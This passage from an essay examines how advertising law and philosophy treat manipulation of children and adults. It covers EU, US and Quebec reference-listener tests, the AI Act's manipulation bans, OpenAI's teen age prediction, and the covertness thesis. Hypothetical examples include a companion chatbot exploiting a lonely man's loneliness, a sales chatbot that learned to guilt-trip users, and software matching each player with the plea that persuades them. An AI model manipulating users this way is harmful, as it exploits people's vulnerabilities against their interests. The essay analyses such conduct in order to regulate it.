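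It still requires the trader to know the player's age, but under the draft, traders needn't collect extra personal data to identify minors. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, this makes the restrictions on profiling narrower than they sound. A studio that doesn't ask players' ages may never be reasonably certain that any of them are minors. The draft leaves age checks to a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act. A game can treat children differently only if somebody checks players' ages, so the FTC's old difficulty with mixed audiences has become a question of privacy. Children seem willing to accept age checks. In April 2026, 72% of almost 5,000 children surveyed favoured some form of age verification, according to the European Commission's *Commission survey shows children want better rules to ensure digital fairness* (2026). They answered through an EU platform for children's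 participation, though, so they may be more interested in such questions than most.

Early critics mainly doubt whether the draft does enough. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the draft but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Ströbele Romero (2026) warns that one of the rules could become the new cookie banner. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see real advances but question the draft's scope and coherence, and leave open how well it would protect people from AI agents.

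### Isn't this the parents' job?

The *Post* editorial of 1978 complained that the FTC wanted to protect "children from the weaknesses of their parents". Small children rarely buy cereal, so a parent can always say no. Beales thinks this argument has grown stronger. In 1980, 1% of American households had a video recorder and 20% had cable television. By 2003 the figures were 91.5% and 70%, so parents could easily find programmes without commercials. He argues that the FTC has done well when it has dealt with things parents can't control, such as a misleading toy commercial or a charge on the phone bill, and badly when it has tried to take over decisions that parents can make.

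Westen replies that if parents really made the decisions, industry wouldn't spend $15 billion a year advertising to children. The spending suggests that children influence what their parents buy, but it doesn't show that parents are unable to refuse. He also argues that deceiving a child is wrong even if she has a parent to protect her, which is a better argument because it doesn't depend on who pays. The majority in *Irwin Toy* took a similar view when they accepted that Quebec could stop advertisers from using children to get their parents to buy. Children also have little power to object themselves. Jeffery (2024) points out in a brief to the Canadian Senate that a person must be at least eighteen to formally request an investigation of a misleading advertisement under Canada's Competition Act.

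Beales's own standard gives a regulator good reason to act against the fox. The girl's father can record a cartoon and skip the commercials, but he can't cut the fox's plea out of the game, because it is part of the story. If she can tap the button without him, he is in the same position as the parents who got the Popeye phone bill. Requiring his approval for each purchase would fix that. Approving a virtual currency once, as the Digital Fairness Act would allow, gives him less control, because he might agree to 500 acorns on Saturday and the fox could then ask his daughter for them all week.

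## Which listener should a rule have in mind?

The fox's studio can't interview every player before showing them an advertisement. If a rule depends on what listeners can recognize, the studio needs a reference listener, a typical recipient to plan for. Lawmakers and courts have defined this listener very differently. In the United States, the reference listener may be a child, a dying patient or a doctor, depending on the audience. In the European Union it is usually a fairly careful adult, and in Quebec it is a credulous one.

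To compare them, suppose the studio advertises its ice castle with a picture of the fox and a headline in large letters: "THE ICE CASTLE: 99¢". The line underneath, in smaller but readable type, is "for the first week, then $4.99 a week until you cancel". Every word is true. The studio runs the advertisement in a weather app that the whole family uses and in a game for small children. Many places also have special rules on subscriptions, but the general tests are enough to show how the choice of listener matters.

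### The American test follows the audience

The FTC (1983) set out the American test in a policy statement on deception. An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that affects their choice. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children, the agency considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. This can lower or raise the standard. When a company markets a cure to terminally ill people, the agency takes into account that they may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims. It judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

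In the weather app, the reference listener for the castle advertisement is an ordinary adult, not necessarily a careful reader. The FTC recognizes that reasonable people may only glance at a headline, and that accurate text further down may not correct the impression it leaves. If an advertisement has several reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for that one. Somebody glancing at the fox could reasonably think the castle costs 99 cents, so the studio would probably lose unless the second line was hard to miss. In the children's game it would almost certainly lose, because a six-year-old might read both lines aloud and still not know what a subscription is.

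The American test also depends on the persuader's intent. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it. If the studio's emails show that it hoped people would overlook the second line, it can't easily argue that only a fool would have done so. Rudinow's definition of manipulation similarly counts a weakness that the manipulator merely believes is there.

### Europe's fairly careful adult

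The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) uses the average consumer as its main reference listener, defined as someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". National courts and authorities have to judge how this person would typically react, and the directive states that this is not a statistical test. A survey in which 60% of people misread the castle advertisement might influence a judge, but it wouldn't decide the case. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary published on a European consumer law blog, concludes that judges are really deciding how much protection consumers should get.

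The court takes account of children and other vulnerable groups in two situations. If a trader aims an advertisement at a group, the court considers its effect on the average member of that group. The court does the same for an advertisement aimed at everyone if it is likely to distort the decisions only of people whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them particularly susceptible, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this.

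Read literally, the word "only" leaves a gap. Suppose the 99-cent headline fools most children and a fifth of adults. The advertisement passes the general test because the average adult isn't fooled, and the special test doesn't apply because children aren't the only people it fools.

The castle advertisement might well pass in the weather app, since two short lines are not much to read, but the studio couldn't count on this. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, cite an earlier case in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a trader can supply all the required information and still mislead people by overemphasizing part of it. In the children's game, the reference listener would be the average small child, and the advertisement would almost certainly fail.

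### Can a careful adult have biases?

People can read every line of an offer and still make a poor choice because of how the seller presents it. In November 2024, the Court of Justice considered whether the average consumer can have this weakness. The case concerned Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered personal loans together with insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. The insurance was optional, but customers received both contracts to sign at the same time. Italy's competition authority found that many mistook the two for a single offer. It asked the bank to leave seven days between the signatures, and in 2019 it fined the bank €4.7 million.

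The bank appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer should still be defined as the perfectly rational *homo economicus* of economic theory. Without using that term, the court held that cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment, can impair even the average consumer's decisions. But the risk of a bias doesn't make a sales method unfair unless someone establishes that, in the particular circumstances, the method could materially distort a reasonably careful person's behaviour. The court also held that offering a loan and insurance together isn't always unfair, and left the verdict on the bank to the Italian courts.

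Hinrichs and De Hert call this a very cautious update. They think the threshold is high and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently. Still, the ruling lets a court find a sales method unfair even if its targets understood the offer. That fits the evidence on warnings, many of which told people exactly what was going on but hardly reduced the persuasion.

The court also accepted that once an authority has found a trader's method unfair, it can order a cooling-off period if no equally effective measure would restrict the business less. This remedy doesn't depend on what the listener recognizes. A day's wait between the fox's plea and the purchase would help the girl even if she never worked out who was behind the fox.

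### Quebec's credulous consumer

Jean-Marc Richard received an "Official Sweepstakes Notification" in the mail from *Time* magazine's publisher. Sentences in bold capitals suggested that he had won US$833,337. Smaller print added the condition that he hold the winning entry, and the rules, also in small print, gave the odds in a random draw as one in 120 million. Richard sent back the coupon, subscribed to the magazine and waited for his cheque. When he contacted the company, he learned that he hadn't won and that the manager who had signed the letter didn't exist.

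Quebec's Court of Appeal ruled that the letter wasn't misleading, because it wouldn't fool a consumer "with an average level of intelligence, scepticism and curiosity". The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this standard in *Richard v. Time Inc* (2012). It reasoned that Quebec's legislature had wanted to protect vulnerable people, so courts should imagine an average consumer who is "credulous and inexperienced" and takes only ordinary care to notice what is "staring him or her in the face". Under the Supreme Court's test, a court works out the general impression this consumer would get from a first look at the whole advertisement, then checks whether that impression is true. The letter failed this test even though it didn't necessarily contain a false statement.

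European and Quebec law describe the average consumer in nearly opposite ways. Hinrichs and De Hert note that the European court distinguishes its average consumer from a "very credulous or naïve" one, which is roughly how Quebec law describes its average consumer.

Whether the letter was misleading did not depend on what Richard himself understood, because the test ignores the claimant's personal characteristics. The judges also ruled out the defence that a customer had seen through the deception and suffered no harm from it. To have a contract undone, a customer must still show that she saw the misleading message and that it led to the contract. So a customer who half suspected a trick can win, which she could not do if the rule depended on what she actually recognized.

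| Reference listener | Castle advertisement in the weather app | Same advertisement in the children's game |
|---|---|---|
| US: a reasonable member of the audience | Probably deceptive, unless the second line is hard to miss | Deceptive |
| EU: the average consumer, or the average member of a vulnerable group | Could go either way | Unfair |
| Quebec: a credulous and inexperienced consumer | Misleading | Misleading, and Quebec bans advertising directed at under-13s anyway |

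All three systems would probably reject the advertisement in the children's game, so the choice of reference listener matters more for adults. The studio can easily meet Quebec's standard here, because it only has to print both prices in the same size. The standard is harder to meet when a message is difficult to simplify. For example, a medicine advertisement might have to leave out details that a careful reader would want so that a credulous reader couldn't misunderstand it.

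### Which parts of the AI Act depend on awareness?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals with manipulation in two provisions. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or is meant to, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

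The Act leaves most of these terms undefined, so companies rely on the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The law firm Freshfields and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describe how the Commission interprets the terms, only some of which depend on what the listener notices.

| Part of Article 5(1) | Does it depend on the listener's awareness? |
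|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques | Mostly. The person is unaware of the influence, how it works or what it does. |
| Purposefully manipulative techniques | No. What matters is what the technique is designed to do, and the ban covers people who notice it but can't resist. |
| Deceptive techniques | Partly. The person is usually unaware, but the ban also covers people who are aware and still can't resist. |
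| Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | Only through the group. The Commission assumes that such groups may be less able to recognize or resist manipulation. |
| Material distortion of behaviour | No. The person's ability to make an informed decision has to suffer appreciably. |
| Significant harm | No, although harm may count as more serious if the victim is vulnerable. |

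The Act therefore doesn't adopt the covertness thesis, since influence that a person notices can still be illegal manipulation. But awareness still matters under an exception. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission treats a system that appeals to emotions as lawful if it is transparent and gives accurate information. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely man that it will use his loneliness to sell him things, and then does so with accurate descriptions. He knows about the technique and may still be unable to resist it. If transparency were a complete defence, the ban would no longer protect people in his position, so it makes more sense to treat transparency as evidence in the company's favour.

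The requirement of significant harm excludes most ordinary selling. One $4.99 purchase of the ice castle wouldn't meet it, but hundreds might, because the Commission also considers cumulative effects. The Commission's example involving children is a talking toy that keeps them interested by encouraging increasingly risky challenges. In another example, a mental health chatbot exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

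The bans also apply when nobody intended the manipulation. A company could train a chatbot to increase sales and find that it had learned to make people feel guilty. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that this could count as manipulation unless the effect was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. This approach is sensible when developers may not know which methods their systems have learned.

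Both provisions have applied since February 2025, and the Commission and national authorities began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to the EUbusiness report *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The guidelines are not binding (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Prohibited AI practices*), but the European Commission still refers companies to them on its *AI Act* page. The latest change to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), and the same maximum applies to the bans on manipulation.

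### When the audience is one person

A reference listener makes the most sense when many people get the same message. A speaker at the FTC's 2022 workshop *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* said that children used to see the same television commercials, but now "every child is an audience of one". Language models can go further and write a new message for each person.

American regulators have already begun to narrow the group whose understanding counts. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) describe a marketer who uses online data to find people with high cholesterol who speak a particular foreign language and don't understand English. The marketer sends them an advertisement in their language but discloses the product's typical results only in English. The FTC would judge that disclosure from the perspective of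 those people, none of whom could read it. In principle the same approach could work for an audience of one, but a regulator would have to know what that person had seen and why the software had chosen it.

Averages can also hide the effect. Suppose the studio has a hundred pleas for the fox, and each persuades a different 1% of players. A regulator who tests any one plea on a typical audience will find that 99% of people ignore it, so every plea will pass. But if the studio's software can match each player with the right plea, it can persuade all of them. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a related point about Article 5, that the average consumer's perspective may be little help with highly personalized messages. A regulator would need to test the software that chooses the messages, on the people it chooses them for.

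One alternative to averages is to measure what each listener can recognize or resist. The studio could then leave out the sad scene for players who can't resist it. But the studio could also exploit the father and the girl if it had a record that he buys things after eleven at night, or that she has never refused an animal in distress. The marketer in the FTC's example had the same choice. It knew that its audience couldn't read English, and could have used that knowledge to translate the disclosure.

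Lawmakers can reduce this danger by limiting what companies measure and what they may do with the results. A company might record only whether a player is under 18, keep that record away from its sales team, and delete the data behind it. Or it could give everyone the protection and measure nothing. Either way, safeguards will match people's needs less closely, so some people will get ones they don't need and others will miss ones that would have helped.

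### Guessing who is a teenager

OpenAI has chosen to sort ChatGPT's users by age, and its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for treating those aged 13 to 17. One is to treat teenagers like teenagers, "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults". ChatGPT should also take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous activities, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. These dangers come mostly from what a conversation is about, whereas advertising law deals with how a message influences someone.

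OpenAI's advertising policy is closer to the rules for television. In January 2026, the company announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT but wouldn't show them to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. An adult can therefore see an advertisement that a seventeen-year-old can't, regardless of how well either understands advertising. Withholding advertisements leaves open how the chatbot itself may persuade a teenager in conversation.

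The prediction comes from a model that OpenAI began to introduce in December 2025 so that it wouldn't have to rely on users to give their real age. The company has said the model uses signs such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is usually active. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the under-18 rules and offers adults ways to prove their age.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Its age classifier correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

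| | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as under 18 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Not flagged | 10,000 | 855,000 | 865,000 |
| All accounts | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier misses 10,000 minors, who get the adult version. A third of the flagged accounts belong to adults. The classifier wrongly flags only one adult in twenty, but there are nine times as many adults as minors. If only 2% of the accounts belonged to minors, nearly three quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to adults.

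The company can miss fewer minors by flagging more people when in doubt. Suppose a more cautious setting catches 98% of minors and wrongly flags 15% of adults. It misses 2,000 minors instead of 10,000, but wrongly flags 135,000 adults instead of 45,000. The company then wrongly flags about eleven more adults for each additional minor it catches.

Whether the cautious setting is worth it depends on what happens to a flagged account. If the account only stops showing advertisements, the adult loses little and the company loses some revenue, so the setting is easy to defend. If ChatGPT also becomes more guarded about sex or dangerous activities, an adult may miss information she needs, or have to prove her age to get it. A company could use different settings for different safeguards.

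The flags are also valuable to anyone who wants to sell to teenagers. In the example, a random account has a 10% chance of belonging to a minor and a flagged one has a 67% chance, so an advertiser with the list could find teenagers almost seven times as efficiently. OpenAI's advertising policy forbids one such use on its own service, but the protection depends on the company following the policy and keeping the list secure.

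### Is it condescending to assume less?

Some people object that a low standard insults the people it is meant to protect. A seventeen-year-old who edits her school newspaper may know more about advertising than her parents do. Many people in Quebec would be surprised that the law there treats the average consumer as credulous. In his dissent in *Irwin Toy*, Justice McIntyre raised a more serious version of this objection, that authorities have often justified keeping information from people by claiming they couldn't handle it.

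One reply is that a reference listener sets a standard for the persuader's conduct and doesn't describe anyone in particular. Putting a ramp on a building doesn't imply that every visitor uses a wheelchair. If the studio has to print $4.99 as large as 99¢, the aunt loses nothing and has no reason to feel insulted. Another reply is that even a reasonably careful adult can have biases, as the court accepted in *Compass Banca*. Hinrichs and De Hert mention scholars who go further and want the law to treat vulnerability as a universal condition instead of a property of special groups. That removes the stigma but gives a company less guidance on when a child needs more protection than her father.

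These replies work well for rules that restrict only the persuader. They are weaker when a rule takes something away from the listener, as when a chatbot won't discuss a subject with a seventeen-year-old because it would be risky for a thirteen-year-old. She has a real complaint, and telling her that the rule is meant for someone else doesn't do much to answer it. An adult whom the classifier wrongly flags as a minor can at least prove their age. That wouldn't help the seventeen-year-old, because her age was classified correctly and her objection is that she can handle more than the rule assumes.

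## Can influence be manipulative when the listener recognizes it?

The European Commission reads the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques as protecting people who notice a technique but can't resist it. If the covertness thesis is true, these people aren't being manipulated, because manipulation has to be hidden. Philosophers on both sides agree that someone who schemes behind a victim's back is manipulative. They disagree about whether the same is true of open guilt trips, open temptation, and advertisements that move people who know how they work. The dispute matters for rules because if the definition of manipulation requires hiding, a persuader can avoid the rules by being open about the technique.

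### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defend the best-known version of the thesis. They say that manipulating someone means influencing her decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting her weaknesses as a decision-maker. Influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to understand what was affecting her choice. This last condition excludes people who just weren't paying attention, such as the father when he taps the fox's button half asleep on a train. *Online Manipulation* (2019), a longer article by the same three authors, sets a condition he meets more easily. It requires only that the person is unaware of the influence, or that the influence defeats assumptions she can usually rely on.

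The thesis clearly distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Susser and colleagues imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she offers overtime pay, or points out that customers shop later on summer evenings, so longer shifts will bring more commission. She coerces them if she threatens to fire anyone who goes home. In all these cases the staff know what she is doing and can explain afterwards why they stayed. But if she makes the threat without the power to fire anyone, the staff are wrong about how she is influencing them, and she has manipulated them by deception. Susser and colleagues say that people feel used after a real threat and played after a fake one.

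If manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, it is hard to distinguish from persuasion and coercion. Klenk explains the problem in *(Online) Manipulation*. If the target goes along willingly, it is unclear what the manipulator did wrong, and if she goes along unwillingly, he seems to have coerced her. The covertness thesis, which says that manipulation must be hidden, avoids this dilemma because the target goes along willingly but doesn't know what is influencing her. Klenk goes on to reject the thesis.

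It also explains how someone can manipulate a person into a better decision. In another of Susser and colleagues' examples, a man loves martinis but knows he shouldn't drink. One group of friends parade fine martinis in front of him until he has one. Another group, knowing he worries about his weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, without telling him why, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues think only the second group manipulated him. He knew the first group were tempting him and could weigh that like anything else. If he found out why the articles were posted, he would realize that his friends had been steering a decision he thought was his own.

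Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, dispute the view that manipulation takes away a person's authorship of her decisions. They argue that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether online manipulation reduces autonomy.

### How much has to stay hidden?

Almost nobody understands everything that affects their choices, so the thesis needs some limit on what counts as hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this problem using the example of graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. He asked whether a government manipulates smokers unless it also explains the psychology that makes the pictures work.

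Susser and colleagues argue that picture warnings on cigarettes are not hidden influence, because an ordinary smoker can guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work, by informing and disgusting him. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking instead. On their view, an influence isn't hidden if people have a rough but accurate idea of who is influencing them, why and how, even if they can't name the tactic.

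The authors apply the same standard to the ride-hailing company Uber, which sent drivers messages urging them to keep driving when they tried to stop for the day. They call this pressure rather than manipulation, since drivers can see what the messages are for. They would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly timed the messages to when a driver's bills were due. The father's case is similar. He can guess that a studio lets players get attached before it asks for money, but he probably wouldn't guess that the fox waited until eleven at night because his record showed that he gives in at that hour.

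### Manipulation in plain sight

The best-known counterexamples to the thesis involve influence that the target can hardly miss. Klenk collects five, three from other philosophers and two of his own.

Anne Barnhill's example is about Janice, who has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. Janice cancels the trip.

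In Moti Gorin's example, Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he doesn't hide why he is doing it. After a particularly stressful event, she gives in. Her work suffers, and Adams gets the job.

One of Klenk's examples is Zaire, a marketer who is an expert in targeting advertisements. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She hadn't planned to have children. She knows why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to doubt her decision.

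Zaire's case is realistic, since many experiments have found that people who know about an influence are moved by it anyway. But it is the least clear of the three cases. The advertisements may have reminded her of something she does want, which wouldn't be manipulation on most accounts. A defender of the thesis could also say that she understands how such advertisements work in general but doesn't notice how a particular one is affecting her.

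The way people ordinarily use the word "manipulation" supports Klenk's view that manipulation need not be hidden. Klenk's Cardiff University blog post, *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), cites a study of deceptive web design whose title begins "I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it". The philosopher Allen Wood goes further and finds manipulation without deception "more appalling than reassuring", which would be a misuse of the word if manipulation had to be hidden.

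Susser and colleagues deny that Barnhill's and Gorin's examples are manipulation. They say that a target who can't resist the influence has been coerced, while one who can resist and doesn't has acted on bad reasons. Either way, she knew what was happening and the decision was hers.

This is a fair description of Janice, whose parents' fear is a real consideration, though she may give it too much weight. It is much less convincing about Wilson. The authors say that coercion removes every acceptable alternative, but Adams removes none, since Wilson can refuse the glass and go home. She drinks even though she thinks she shouldn't, so she hasn't decided that a drink would be worth it. The authors say that such an inner struggle proves the final choice was the drinker's own. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Adams left her alone to make it. He chose this method because he knew where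 her self-control would fail, and the authors' own definition of manipulation includes exploiting that kind of weakness.

They also suspect that most people who seem to manipulate openly have tried and failed to hide what they were doing. This may well be true of most guilt trips, but Adams never tried to hide anything.

### What follows if noticing cancels manipulation

Another of Klenk's arguments doesn't depend on how anyone feels about these examples. Suppose a car salesman tells a customer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in that car. The salesman hopes the customer won't notice the appeal to his pride, but the customer does. According to the covertness thesis, the salesman didn't manipulate him.

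1. Whether the salesman manipulated anyone depends on how the customer reacted. The salesman's words and purpose would have been the same if the customer had noticed nothing.
2. Luck can therefore remove the manipulation. The customer might have seen through the salesman only because he happened to read an article about sales tricks that morning.
3. A target who can prevent manipulation by noticing it plausibly has a duty to do so. People who fail to notice would then be partly at fault for what was done to them.
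4. Governments could reduce manipulation either by making persuaders more open or by making the public more alert. Educating the public is usually easier politically than restricting companies, so policy will drift towards education.

The point about luck is less damaging than it looks. If a man bends down to tie his shoelace and a bullet meant to kill him passes overhead, the shooter has committed attempted murder instead of murder, but nobody concludes that the definition of murder is wrong. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about lying and deceiving. Someone who says what he knows to be false has lied whether or not his listener believes him, but he has deceived her only if she does. They treat manipulation like deception, as something that happens only when the attempt succeeds.

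The supposed duty to detect manipulation is the weakest part of the argument. A woman who leaves her window open could have prevented a burglary, but this doesn't make her partly guilty of it. The covertness thesis also has some protection from the argument, because its definition counts people as victims only if they couldn't easily have become aware of the influence. But this leaves careless people, such as the father on the train, with no complaint at all.

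Klenk's worry about policy is a prediction, and education isn't always a bad answer to hidden influence. Shops teach cashiers to spot forged banknotes, and forgery is still a crime. But a cashier who spots a forged note avoids losing the money, while a child who has learned what commercials are for may want the cereal as much as before. If influence had to be hidden to count as manipulation, a government could report that its lessons had eliminated the manipulation even though the company was selling as much cereal to as many children. This is the most serious of the four consequences for anyone writing a rule.

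### Two ways to repair the thesis

A defender could say that manipulation is influence the persuader tries to hide, whether or not he succeeds. The salesman tried to hide his influence, so he manipulated his customer, however alert the customer was. Klenk agrees that this definition would deal with luck and the duty to notice, but he says that the thesis's main defenders explicitly reject it. That claim is hasty, because Susser and colleagues write that "it is the attempted covertness that is central to manipulation", and say only that a manipulator fails if his target becomes aware.

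The repair also doesn't cover Adams, who hid nothing. It may not cover the fox either, since the studio doesn't need to hide what a five-year-old will miss in plain view. The FTC's lawyers had the same problem in 1978 with cereal commercials that concealed nothing from the adults watching. To protect the girl, the rule would have to count relying on something the listener won't notice as "hiding". This extension is reasonable, but it requires a regulator to ask what the studio knew about its players, not just whether it concealed something.

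Another repair is to separate what the manipulator does from what happens to the target, so that the salesman acted manipulatively even though the customer wasn't manipulated. Klenk likes this distinction and uses a similar one, but he doesn't think it can rescue the covertness thesis, which he takes to be about the manipulator's behaviour. Yet Susser and colleagues had already drawn the distinction in their longer article, where they reserve "manipulation" for successful cases and use "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They concentrate on the practices because it is often very hard to find out how a strategy affected a particular person.

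The distinction fits the case of the family with the phone game. The studio used a manipulative practice that worked on the girl but not on her aunt. The distinction also suggests that the law could ban manipulative practices in general and compensate only the people they worked on. Quebec's consumer law already works roughly this way, with a further test for customers who want a contract undone. But the ban still depends on the listener, because a company can only expect a strategy to go unnoticed by some typical person, so the regulator must still choose a reference listener.

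This revision answers most of Klenk's general argument against the thesis. Adams's campaign is still a counterexample, because no reasonable person would expect Wilson not to notice it.

### Influence that doesn't care about reasons

Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. In *(Online) Manipulation*, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows her any reasons she may have for doing so. The test is whether he would have used the same method even if it didn't show her those reasons. A meditation app's reminders aren't manipulative if the company sends them because they help users see why they might want to pause, but they are if it would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app.

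The word "careless" misled some readers, since many manipulators plan carefully. Klenk (2024) therefore switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*. He also extended the view to systems that nobody designed to manipulate. For example, YouTube's "watch next" feature serves to keep people watching, and it selects videos without regard to whether they show viewers a reason to watch.

This definition is persuader-side, so whether the listener notices makes no difference. The fox counts as manipulative towards all three members of the family if the studio tried forty versions and kept the one that sold best. A regulator could look for what the studio measured when it chose. The listener still matters somewhat, because a studio that did want to show players their reasons would have to consider what they could understand. That takes more work when the audience is young, since a sentence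 that explains the offer to the aunt may explain nothing to a five-year-old.

The definition is also broad. Klenk accepts that it counts many ordinary sales as manipulative, along with a politician who gives voters excellent arguments only because they win votes. He replies that "manipulation" needn't be a term of criticism, so calling something manipulative leaves open whether it is wrong. That is consistent, but a legislature couldn't ban manipulation in this sense without a second test to pick out the bad cases, which the definition doesn't supply.

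The guilt trip is also a problem for Klenk, who says that his account classifies all the examples he collected as manipulation. Mike believes that Janice ought to feel guilty about frightening her parents. He may think that he is showing her an excellent reason to stay at home and that she has been refusing to look at it. If so, he isn't indifferent to her reasons, and Klenk would have to either say that Mike isn't manipulating her or explain why sincere people can be indifferent without knowing it.

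### Respecting a person's ability to think it over

Sunstein defines manipulation by how the persuader treats the listener's judgment. In 2016 he called influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the first chapter of his recent book, describes it as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He treats covert influence as a common form of manipulation, but not the only one.

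Sunstein's book *Manipulation* (2025) opens with a covert case. In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether this would change the emotions they expressed. But Sunstein condemns open pressure just as readily. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he says that you manipulate people when you tell them how sad and distressed you will be if they don't like your book. He also calls manipulation "a form of trickery" there. That description fits the example poorly, because nobody in it has been tricked.

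Susser and colleagues objected to the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's older definition. Sunstein had said that hidden manipulation might be justified to rescue a kidnapping victim. They argue that if it is justified, the rescuers presumably appealed to the kidnapper's reflection as much as they needed to, so by Sunstein's definition they didn't manipulate him. The 2025 wording drops "sufficiently", but someone still has to judge what respect requires.

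Manipulation is hardest to judge when the listener is a small child. Respect for a five-year-old plausibly requires a studio to keep away from decisions she can't think through, or to take them to her father. The studio might claim instead that if she has little capacity for reflective choice, there is little for it to disrespect. That is less plausible, but Sunstein's definition is compatible with both readings, so a legislator can't use it to decide how to treat children.

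Sunstein's legal proposals are narrower than his definition. He wants a right not to be manipulated, but in a later chapter he warns that such a right could easily be too vague or too broad, and suggests starting with the most egregious practices. His examples, which he compares to theft, are hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. Both work largely because people don't notice them, so hiding matters a lot to what he would ban first, even though he doesn't think manipulation has to be hidden.

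### Whose standards count?

In an influential 1996 account, Robert Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move the levers away from those settings. Noggle and his critics disagree about who decides the ideal settings.

Noggle thinks the manipulator's standards determine whether influence is manipulative. As Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, this makes manipulation similar to lying, which depends on what the liar takes to be true. Jason Hanna thinks the standards are objective, so influence can be manipulative even if the persuader sincerely believes it is improving someone's judgment. Barnhill adds that the target must fall short of the standards in ways that are typically or likely against the target's own interest. Barnhill's position on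 whose standards count is less clear. Susser and colleagues read her as appealing to what is objectively in the target's interest, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view that our use of the word "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point.

Whether Mike is manipulating Janice can depend on which standard we use. He thinks extreme guilt is the right response to what she is doing, so he isn't manipulating her by Noggle's standard. But if her guilt is far out of proportion to a weekend in New York, he is manipulating her by Hanna's standard.

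Neither standard would be easy to enforce. A regulator applying Noggle's standard to the fox would need evidence of what the designers believed. That evidence might well exist, since nobody at the studio can think that the fox's friends are really stuck. But a designer who sincerely believed that the castle was worth the tears would not violate the standard. A court applying Hanna's standard would have to decide how sorry a person ought to feel for an animated fox. Courts are used to deciding whether a price is accurate, but it is hard to see what evidence would show how much pity is right.

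Noggle has since changed his position, and in his 2025 book *Manipulation* he argues that all ordinary manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is meant to cover both trickery, which gives the target a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure, which gets her to act against her own better judgment. The account fits Wilson's case very well. She knows that she shouldn't drink and knows what Adams is doing, but she makes the mistake anyway.

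One of Klenk's examples is harder for the account to explain. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. If he means it, eating a bad lunch is probably the sensible thing to do. Carola has made no obvious mistake, yet Mark's threat is emotional blackmail. Noggle could answer that her mistake is giving in to a pattern she would do better to break, but this won't be true of every such threat.

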